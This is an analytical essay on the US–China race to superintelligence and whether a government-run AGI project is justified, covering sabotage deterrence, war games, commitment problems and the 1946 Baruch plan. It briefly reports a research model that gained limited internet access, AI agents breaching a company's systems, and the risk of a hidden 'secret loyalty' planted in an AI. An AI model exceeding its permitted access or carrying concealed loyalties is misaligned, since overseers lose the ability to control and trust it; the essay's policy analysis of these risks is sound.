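With faster progress, a two-year lead would mean a larger gap in capability, which would help to intimidate a rival. But it wouldn't give the leader more time for caution. Automated researchers could do more safety work each month, but some of it, such as watching how a system behaves over time or getting officials to agree on what to do, would still take months.

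For the deal to work, China must also know that it is losing. Aschenbrenner's project would do its research in secret, so the United States would have to reveal enough to convince Beijing without showing it how to catch up. Revealing this would also show Beijing how little time it had left to respond.

### If the spies succeed, and if they fail

Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead would be in danger whether or not the United States kept its secrets. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the lead shrinks. If they can't, China faces permanent inferiority and has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. "Preemption" here means such an attack, though several of the writers below call it "preventive attack."

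Any Chinese attack would probably be limited. China would gain nothing by starting an all-out nuclear war to avoid American domination, but it might think that cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons could destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. Chinese leaders could hope that an American president would not answer with an all-out nuclear strike. They would also have to act before the system was finished, because if it gave the United States a decisive advantage, nobody could attack it safely afterwards.

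Tighter security helps against spies but may make an attack easier, because an enemy would need to hit fewer targets if the work were kept on a few closed sites. Katzke and Futerman add that constant surveillance might put off some of the best researchers.

In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has lost its own reason to race.
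- **The United States hides how close it is.** Katzke and Futerman doubt this is possible, because China could watch power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project.
- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** It might then prefer to keep racing, but the race would have to be close, and the safety margin that justified the American sprint would be gone.

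The last condition is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants China to be sure that it will lose, but according to this argument, that certainty would give China its strongest reason to attack.

He partly agrees, writing that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A footnote explains that each side will want to disable the other's computing clusters before the other can build missile defences or drone swarms. He also worries about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and compares its position to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. China could cut into an American lead by seizing or blockading the island, without attacking American territory.

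Katzke and Futerman's list leaves out some possibilities. Spying can partly succeed, shrinking a two-year lead to one year. China might also fully understand superintelligence and still not attack, because it fears retaliation or expects second place to be tolerable. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests another reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and put it to better use, in which case an attack would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

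History gives some support to both sides. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. No nuclear power has bombed another's weapons laboratories to keep it from getting ahead, but none has believed that its rival was months away from making its deterrent useless. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that a country could respond in extreme ways because it thinks it is losing, whether or not it is right.

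### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They accept much of Aschenbrenner's case. According to Wildeford's summary in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, their argument starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. But they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it assumes that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk that an uncontrolled system kills everyone, rather than act to prevent either. A project on that scale would also be hard to hide.

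Hendrycks and his co-authors propose using the threat of sabotage to create stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project. Rivals might begin by secretly spoiling training runs and go on to damage data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The proposal also includes controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and investment to keep the United States competitive.

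In the language of the games, sabotage lowers T, the payoff for racing alone. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint 3. If rivals can stop a lone racer with probability k, and a stopped project is worth 0 to its owner, racing alone is worth 5(1 − k). That falls below 3 once k is above 40 per cent, so sabotage could discourage a sprint even if it failed more often than it worked. (Root's model, in which sabotage is the bad equilibrium itself, shows what happens if countries use it constantly.)

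The threat must still be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats several objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised soon after the strategy appeared. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to start one. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack, so the threat might encourage countries to rush to build it. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may wrongly conclude that one has happened.

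Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because each could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to rush to attack. Under MAIM, by contrast, peace depends on each side being ready to strike first.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country might miss the signs that its rival was about to become dominant, or might mistake ordinary activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are more sympathetic to deterrence, think it could prevent a race for a while but would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. They also warn that if data centres became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to threaten them. The security that Aschenbrenner wants could therefore leave China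 to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

A threat that isn't credible can't stop an American project, but Mazarr's reasons for doubting the threat also weaken Aschenbrenner's case. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies best to an industry spread over many companies and sites. A national AGI project with one trillion-dollar cluster would be a much easier target. Mazarr also doubts the threat partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than others, with no moment at which one country could impose its will. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also never gets the overwhelming position from which it is supposed to dictate terms.

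He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make their data centres and power supplies harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to survive the transition to AGI in good order whoever builds it first, and they offer no plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

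Mueller observes that a defender has to pay for this kind of protection in advance, while an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Some attacks on AI also cost so little that they are worth trying even with a small chance of success. A threat to retaliate in kind would not necessarily deter a country that is behind, since it might gladly lose its own data centres if the leader lost better ones.

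### What happened in 43 war games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which great powers approach superintelligence. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the final, radically transformative AI is safe.

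Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some attacks were online and others used armed force, and a few games ended with nuclear weapons. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and a team that had led for most of the game could find near the end that a rival had stolen its work. Often more than one team reached the final technology in the same turn, so there was no single winner. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly to gain computing power.

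The facilitators became much more worried about war as a result. They came to think that the trailing country would feel justified in attacking unless it already had an agreement protecting its independence.

These sessions are weak evidence about real governments. The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up their impressions. They designed it mainly for teaching and have written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so the "Chinese leaders" were usually Westerners guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. Each team also had conditions for winning and knew when the last turn had come, while a real president has to live with the consequences of a war. Still, many players worked in AI or were training to, and some of them attacked when they were about to lose. The games show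 that a losing side can easily persuade itself to attack, but not how often a real one would.

### The case for getting there quickly

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period.

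She also expects AGI to help once it exists. It could simulate how a rival might interpret a naval blockade, or trace the economic damage from sanctions, and warn leaders of consequences they had missed. If governments used different systems but shared some methods and assumptions, they might at least agree on a move's likely effects. She thinks many crises escalate because each side misreads the other, so better forecasts could prevent some wars.

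Kreps's argument for moving faster supports a national AGI project less than it seems to, because it assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and computing power. She says the key is to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants closed sites and vetted staff. A secret project would combine the speed Kreps favors with the uncertainty she considers most dangerous. She acknowledges that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its work while its rival hides may lose out.

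Openness between the two countries would prevent wars that start from a mistake, but it would not remove China's motive for war if China correctly saw that it was about to lose permanently. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as progress in AI research since then suggests, the uncertain period will be short even without efforts to shorten it, and governments will have less time to agree on what to reveal.

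Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger comes from speed, because competitors save time by cutting corners. He also warns that a country might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

### Would the leader slow down?

Suppose the United States gains a two-year lead and keeps it. Aschenbrenner's case on safety then depends on American leaders being willing to give up some of that lead. Each month spent on caution would shorten the lead over China by a month, and the leaders would see the benefits of pressing on much more clearly than a danger that might not exist.

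Brundage found signs that competition already affects such choices. The leading American companies all say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. By 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He concedes that testing had also become more efficient.

The war games were more discouraging. In almost all of them, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final technology whether it wanted to delay for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern, though many of these players knew the risks well and had spent the game warning others about them. Some groups agreed to pause earlier, before anyone was close to finishing, and those games tended to end better. This suggests that a leader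 should commit to slowing down while deployment is still far off.

There is now a real case of a developer pausing despite competition, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Strong competitors were close behind, so the fear of being overtaken doesn't always prevent a pause. The pause led OpenAI to cut frontier training off from the live internet.

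But the pause lasted 11 days, about a sixteenth of the six months that Aschenbrenner imagines. OpenAI was also responding to a definite event that had a practical remedy. A government in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have only ambiguous test results and no way of knowing how long a solution would take. Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to slow down at about that time, so a delay put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage. An American president would have no such pledge from Beijing.

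The United States currently leads China by three months, so a six-month pause would leave it three months behind if China kept its pace. China might slow down, since a follower that depends on copying the leader has less to copy when the leader stops. Part of the lead could then survive, but the United States would be relying on this without being able to test it beforehand.

### A promise from a power nobody can stop

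The last step is a deal in which China yields. In the asymmetric game, it does so because it would rather accept American terms than keep racing and lose. This reasoning assumes that China will receive those terms.

The earlier example valued winning at 5 for China, the American deal at 2 and defeat at 0. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing on was worth 1, so China took the deal. Now suppose China thinks the United States will keep its word with probability q, and that a broken promise would be as bad as defeat. The deal is then worth 2q, and China accepts only if q is above one half. China could also attack. If a strike had a 50 per cent chance of restoring an even race, worth 2.5, and otherwise left China beaten, it would be worth 1.25 before counting the harm done by the war itself. If that harm were small, China would have to be over 62 per cent sure that the United States would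 keep its word.

It is hard to see why China would be confident that the United States would keep its promise. States usually keep promises to each other partly because the other side can retaliate, withdraw its cooperation or find allies. A United States with a decisive advantage would, by definition, have nothing to fear from China. Even if it made the promise sincerely in 2030, a president elected in 2032 could break it at no risk. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, because the stronger side can't bind itself to keep a deal that might leave both sides better off.

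American advocates' public statements don't help. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use their AI advantage to achieve an "eternal 1991". Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended, but Chinese leaders are more likely to remember it as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

China could believe the promise more easily if it kept a nuclear force that could still reach American cities, but then it would not be at America's mercy and might refuse the deal. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which is tiny and poor beside the United States and has far fewer nuclear weapons, yet has not given them up. If China could no longer hurt the United States, the pressure to accept the deal would be overwhelming, but China would have to rely on American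 goodwill for the promise to be kept.

Some measures might ease this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see a guarantee of each country's independence as critical, and they suggest building it into the AI systems themselves. Each country would then have to let the other inspect its most secret technology to check that the safeguard was there and couldn't be removed. Mueller mentions that a country could reassure its rival by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. The United States could also start sharing benefits before China gave up its own project. All of these would work best before the lead became decisive, but Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once it was clear that America would win.

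China might also sign without trusting anyone. Japan surrendered in August 1945, although it could not make the Americans keep to the terms, because the alternative was worse. Aschenbrenner expects a beaten rival to "come to the table", which is reasonable for a country in that position. But Japan had already lost most of its navy, and American bombing had destroyed large parts of dozens of its cities. China would have to give in before suffering any defeat, based on a forecast about a technology that nobody had yet used in war.

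### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States has once before tried to use its sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, to reach an agreement. Its monopoly lasted "roughly four years", according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. That is twice as long as the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only in stages, after the system of control was working.

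The Soviet Union objected to the order of events. It would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and trust them to hand the bombs over later. Even then, American scientists would know how to build more. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls. Under this proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

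The monopoly didn't make Stalin more accommodating in other matters either. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while only the United States had the bomb. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb copied from an American design that its spies had obtained. A month earlier, American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The United States misjudged how long its lead would last, and spying did much to shorten it, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. This history gives less support to their view of preemption. The United States chose not to attack the Soviet programme, though some Americans urged it to, and the Soviet Union had no means of destroying the American one.

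After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built far larger arsenals. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and even.

An advocate of a lead can fairly reply that the atomic bomb did not give the United States a decisive advantage in 1946. The United States had about nine bombs that summer and could deliver them only by aircraft, while the Soviet army was the strongest in Europe, so Stalin could reasonably expect to survive a war. Having bombs also did not make it much easier to invent better ones, whereas superintelligence might speed up its own improvement and widen the gap every month. If it did, China would be in a far weaker position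 than the Soviet Union was, and American threats would be more effective.

Other differences make a settlement harder now. The Soviet Union in 1946 had just been America's ally in a world war and could not strike the United States, but China has nuclear missiles and skilled hackers, so it can do great damage before the American project is finished. Baruch and Gromyko were divided over who should give up an advantage first. That problem would be worse if the advantage were decisive, because the side that went first could never correct its mistake.

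Aschenbrenner models his offer on a later precedent, the non-proliferation bargain, which he calls the only path "that's been shown to work". Most countries did agree to forgo the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after the American monopoly ended, and it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union, which by then had thousands of nuclear weapons.

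## Does a government-led project follow from the case for racing?

Even if the United States is right to race, it doesn't follow that the government should lead the effort. The case for racing rests on premises about how soon AGI will arrive, what it would do for the country that has it first, and what rivals are doing. American companies are already building towards AGI with their own money, so the case for a government-led project also needs the premise that the government would do the job better than companies working with its help and under its rules.

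Aschenbrenner argues in *The Project* that racing requires a government-led project, because only such a project could keep out Chinese spies, put superintelligence under a proper chain of command, make hard safety decisions quickly, and pool the West's researchers and chips. But he mostly compares it with start-ups left to themselves. Its advantage is much smaller if the alternative is a company that intelligence agencies protect and a regulator can stop.

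### From contracts to confiscation

At the mild end of the range, the government is only a customer. The Commission's contracts and priority ratings would give companies money and earlier access to supplies but leave them in charge of their research. The law behind those ratings, the Defense Production Act, may allow much more government control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that it lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. A president who sent all the best chips to one project would in effect ban everyone else from training the largest models, even if the government owned no part of any AI company. She adds that people disagree about whether a president could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

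Aschenbrenner's plan is in the middle. The laboratories would merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and private investors would presumably keep a stake.

Other proposals concern who should own the AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest, calling for the state to take the companies over in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*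 (2026). When readers thought he meant a bailout, he republished the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and explained that the owners should get nothing.

| Form of control | Who owns the companies | Who decides what they build | Put forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and priority ratings | Private investors | The companies, with the government as a large customer | The Commission |
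| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Private investors | The government | Described by Hastings-Woodhouse, who doesn't advocate it |
| Merger into a joint venture | Private investors, perhaps with the government | The government and the companies together | Aschenbrenner |
| Small public stake | Mostly private investors | The companies | Altman |
| Half-ownership | The public and private investors | Depends on the votes attached to the shares | Sanders |
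| Seizure | The government | The government | Ackerman |

Ownership and command are separate. A 5 per cent stake would earn the public some money but give officials no power to stop a training run, while the Defense Production Act might give them that power without a stake. The case for racing is about speed, secrecy and control, so if it supports any of these measures, it supports command. It gives no particular reason for the government to own shares.

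### Keeping out spies

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security alone requires a government project. But the government could give companies most of what he asks for, such as vetting, secure buildings and help from the intelligence agencies, while they remain separate. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government assistance, but such assistance is much less than government control.

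Two incidents that came to light in October 2026 suggest that the companies do need help. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

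Cathedral is far weaker than Chinese intelligence, so its success supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the companies' defences. But OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, and Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its weights either. Officials could require tighter vetting and stricter control of outside software as a condition of a contract. A government project would also face insider threats, as the Manhattan Project did from Soviet spies.

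Aschenbrenner expects AGI secrets to need the same protection as the plans for the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. The online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* replies that the government already protects those plans well, although much of the supply chain for both weapons is private and open.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds reasons both for and against expecting a single project to be easier to guard than several. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and try harder. If it grew very large, it might have as many employees and buildings to protect as the separate companies had. The note concludes that the model weights would be harder to steal but that China would want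 them more, and that it is unclear which effect is larger. The security gain is more certain against weaker thieves, such as criminals and small states, who could not increase their efforts as much as China could.

A secret government project that sold no access to its models would prevent competitors from distilling them, an advantage Aschenbrenner doesn't mention in this essay. Chinese companies have apparently kept up partly by distilling American models, which they reach, according to Anthropic, through thousands of fraudulent customer accounts. But a project that sold nothing would also earn nothing, and a company can withhold a model from the public too, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

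Changing who owns the laboratories would not quickly make their hardware secure, because they would still have to buy the same parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's components might bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools into its own data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, and Taiwan makes most of the chips.

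### Money and chips

The Manhattan Project cost an estimated $30 billion in today's dollars, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, more than two and a half times as much, in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In early 2025, investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to Stargate, a private venture to build data centres.

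In 1942 only a government would pay for an atomic bomb, because nobody could sell one. AI has paying customers, so private investors have supplied the money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, underestimated how much they would supply. He calculated that the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people uses. He thought the cost, hundreds of billions of dollars, would exclude every start-up and nearly every large company. Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, has since raised a substantial part of that amount in one day.

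Private investors can lose interest, and they want a product to sell, so they are unlikely to pay for a six-month delay or for defences against a Chinese system. The government could pay for those things without taking over the companies.

Pooling chips is a better argument for a government-led project than pooling money. If three companies of equal size merged, they could put three times as much computing power into one training run. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 (2023) took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 (2019). Measured in doublings, tripling is about an eighth of that increase, or half a year's growth at the pace of those years. That would be valuable to a country whose lead is about three months. But it is a one-time gain, and Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel it out.

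Companies could also pool their chips without a government project, if the government let them. American competition law discourages mergers that create a monopoly, but Congress could make an exception. Forethought doubts that economics alone would lead companies to combine into a single project. If AGI earned more than twice its training cost, two developers could split the revenue and both profit.

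### Would fewer teams be more careful?

On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that companies racing against each other can't risk slowing down, while a merged project could use part of its lead to be more careful. The best-known formal support for this idea is *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

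Each of *n* teams draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everybody. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

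Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A little more safety helps a team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The extra safety also lowers its chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each victory lost to an equally careful rival costs it *es*. The team stops adding precautions when the benefit, 1/*n*, equals the cost, *es*/μ. In equilibrium, therefore,

s = μ / (ne),

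up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, five teams produce a safe AI 20 per cent of the time and two teams 50 per cent of the time. A team with no competitors takes every precaution.

Fewer teams therefore usually means less danger. But an extra team can reduce the danger when each team knows its own capability and hardly minds losing. The leading team is then more likely to be very capable, so it can be careful without losing its lead.

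But enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese company compete with an average enmity of 0.5, because their heads would dislike losing but would survive it. The formula gives a 50 per cent chance of safety. Now suppose the American companies merge into a national project, China forms one too, and both governments regard defeat as a disaster. This halves the number of teams but doubles the average enmity, so the chance of safety is still 50 per cent.

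A second version of the model, in which every team knows all the capabilities, is kinder to a merger. There the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because if it takes too many precautions, a rival will cut its own and overtake it. The leader's safety level is its lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity. Say that the best American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company, whose enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 ahead of China, whose enmity is 1. The domestic rival limits it to a safety level of 10 per cent, while China alone would allow 20 per cent. If the two American companies merge, safety doubles. If China responds to the merger by closing half the gap, safety falls back to 10 per cent. (These numbers are invented to show how the formulas work, and Armstrong and his co-authors don't apply their model to a merger.)

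Whether a merger makes AI safer therefore depends on which competitor is forcing the leader to hurry. In December 2026 the leading American companies were closer to each other than China was to any of them, which favours Aschenbrenner's argument. But a project the government created to beat China would probably make China try harder.

The model also leaves out ways to reduce racing without a merger. Forethought points out that regulators can restrain several companies at once, and that competition can improve safety if customers want safe products and companies look for faults in each other's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow down in September 2026 while remaining rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. That is a good objection to writing detailed standards during one, but Congress could authorize an official in advance to halt training,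 and using that power might take a day.

A government project would also have to be willing to stop. Forethought suspects that stopping would be politically harder for a project whose official purpose was to beat China, even if it had a larger lead. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether such a project should exist, interviewed experts about how to make one safe. She recommends that it decide beforehand which results would halt development, let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and keep open the option of giving up the rush to AGI. The Commission's proposed programme, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, would have none of these safeguards unless Congress added them.

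She does find one useful system that governments already have. Since 1959, CRITIC has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A similar system could carry a laboratory's warning about a dangerous model, and it could presumably work just as well for private laboratories.

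### Who would command it

Outside help does less to solve the problem of who controls the AI. Even if the government guards a company's buildings and inspects its models, the chief executive will still control those models. Aschenbrenner thinks that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. That person would not need the staff to cooperate, since AI would already have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and the habits of the armed forces, which have restrained American governments for centuries. He notes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He is probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

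One of the restraints Aschenbrenner lists is that generals refuse illegal orders. But a president with superintelligence might not need generals, for the same reason that a company's chief executive would not need staff. Aschenbrenner fears dictators whose robot soldiers never disobey, and if superintelligence removes the check that generals provide in China, it also removes it in the United States.

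Katzke and Futerman base their reply on this point. They argue that an advantage decisive against foreign armies would also be decisive at home. The few people controlling the system could overpower every other American institution, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee an agency that powerful, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. Katzke and Futerman think the system itself would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that anyone could work out how to build such a system during a secret race.

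Their argument applies to a company as much as to a government agency, so it supports keeping superintelligence out of any single group's control, not leaving it with a company. Several competing companies might do that better than one project. For example, five American companies could each be a year ahead of China and only weeks apart from one another. The country would then have its lead and no company could dominate the rest, a balance that merging them would remove.

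Aschenbrenner could answer that the balance wouldn't last. If a few months can be decisive between countries during an intelligence explosion, a few weeks might be decisive between companies, and whoever finished first would rule the others. That is a serious risk on his assumptions, and Forethought takes it seriously too, but proposes to prevent it by law. The government could make the leading company sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead. It could also require the company to offer cheap public access to nearly its best models. Both rules would make theft and distillation easier, so they conflict with keeping a lead over China.

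Another difficulty is that Aschenbrenner's main model for a chain of command is the one for nuclear weapons, which gives the American president sole authority to order a launch. Gibbons compares the president to the heads of AI companies, who are also single people making decisions that could eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison useful because it shows the danger of relying on one person in either case. Polls find most Americans uncomfortable with sole authority, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. The nuclear chain of command ensures that officers obey a lawful order from the president, but it does little to address Katzke and Futerman's concern, which is how to restrain the president.

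Congress could design something better for AGI. After the Second World War, it transferred control of the bomb from the army to civilians. Berger (2026), in *Who should hold the keys?*, writes that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission with a monopoly on atomic research, and that Congress opened the field to private industry eight years later. But Truman signed the Act a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a similar delay after superintelligence might be too long. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to set up a board of technical experts at the start, with legal power to forbid the training of a new model. That would be a stronger check than the Senate confirmation of key officials that Aschenbrenner suggests, as long as the people running the project still had to obey the law.

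The government could also command the military use of superintelligence without running its development, much as it lets companies make parts of nuclear weapons but never own a finished one. But a company that trains a model has the finished product as soon as training ends, so officials would need to be at the company before then for their command to matter. This is the best of Aschenbrenner's four reasons for close government involvement, and also the one that makes a badly designed project most dangerous.

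### One project or several

Forethought weighs most of these considerations together and finds it very unclear whether centralizing Western AGI development would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad", and it says readers shouldn't be very confident that it would be good.

Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no American competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Someone inside it could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else relatively weaker. Congress could require it to sell access and accept outside checks, but a monopoly would do so only as long as the policy lasted, whereas competing companies must sell their products to survive.

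They expect little in return. They think China would speed up in response, so the United States would be no more likely to come first. They also think several projects could be secure enough with government help.

This verdict depends on two estimates that others dispute. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and it thinks good regulation of several companies is feasible. It admits that someone who put the danger at 50 per cent, and had watched Congress fail to pass a safety law, could use the same analysis to support a single project. It also suggests that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. A central project might only train and test the basic models, for example, and leave private companies to adapt and sell them. Or the companies might stay separate but need a central body's approval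 to train much more capable models.

They also reject Aschenbrenner's reason for starting early, which is that a single project is inevitable. They expect the government to want heavy involvement, but think it can get this through contracts and partnerships. Aschenbrenner's record also gives some reason to doubt his prediction of a government project, which is a political forecast. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his forecasts about politics less convincing than those about computing and energy.

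### Nationalization for other reasons

Most arguments about nationalization in 2026 were not about how to beat China. Ackerman wants to take the companies from owners he doesn't trust. He complains that Anthropic is promoting a bill that would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He calls public ownership "a sovereignty question", about whether the people or a few rich men will control a dangerous technology. To bring the companies under public ownership, he would use the Defense Production Act, the same law the Commission wanted to use to speed them up.

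His version would probably slow the American effort. France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. If the United States instead paid nothing, investors would have little reason to put another $81 billion into an AI company, and Congress would have to replace their money. That should trouble anyone who wants to win a race, though perhaps not someone who aims to restrain the industry.

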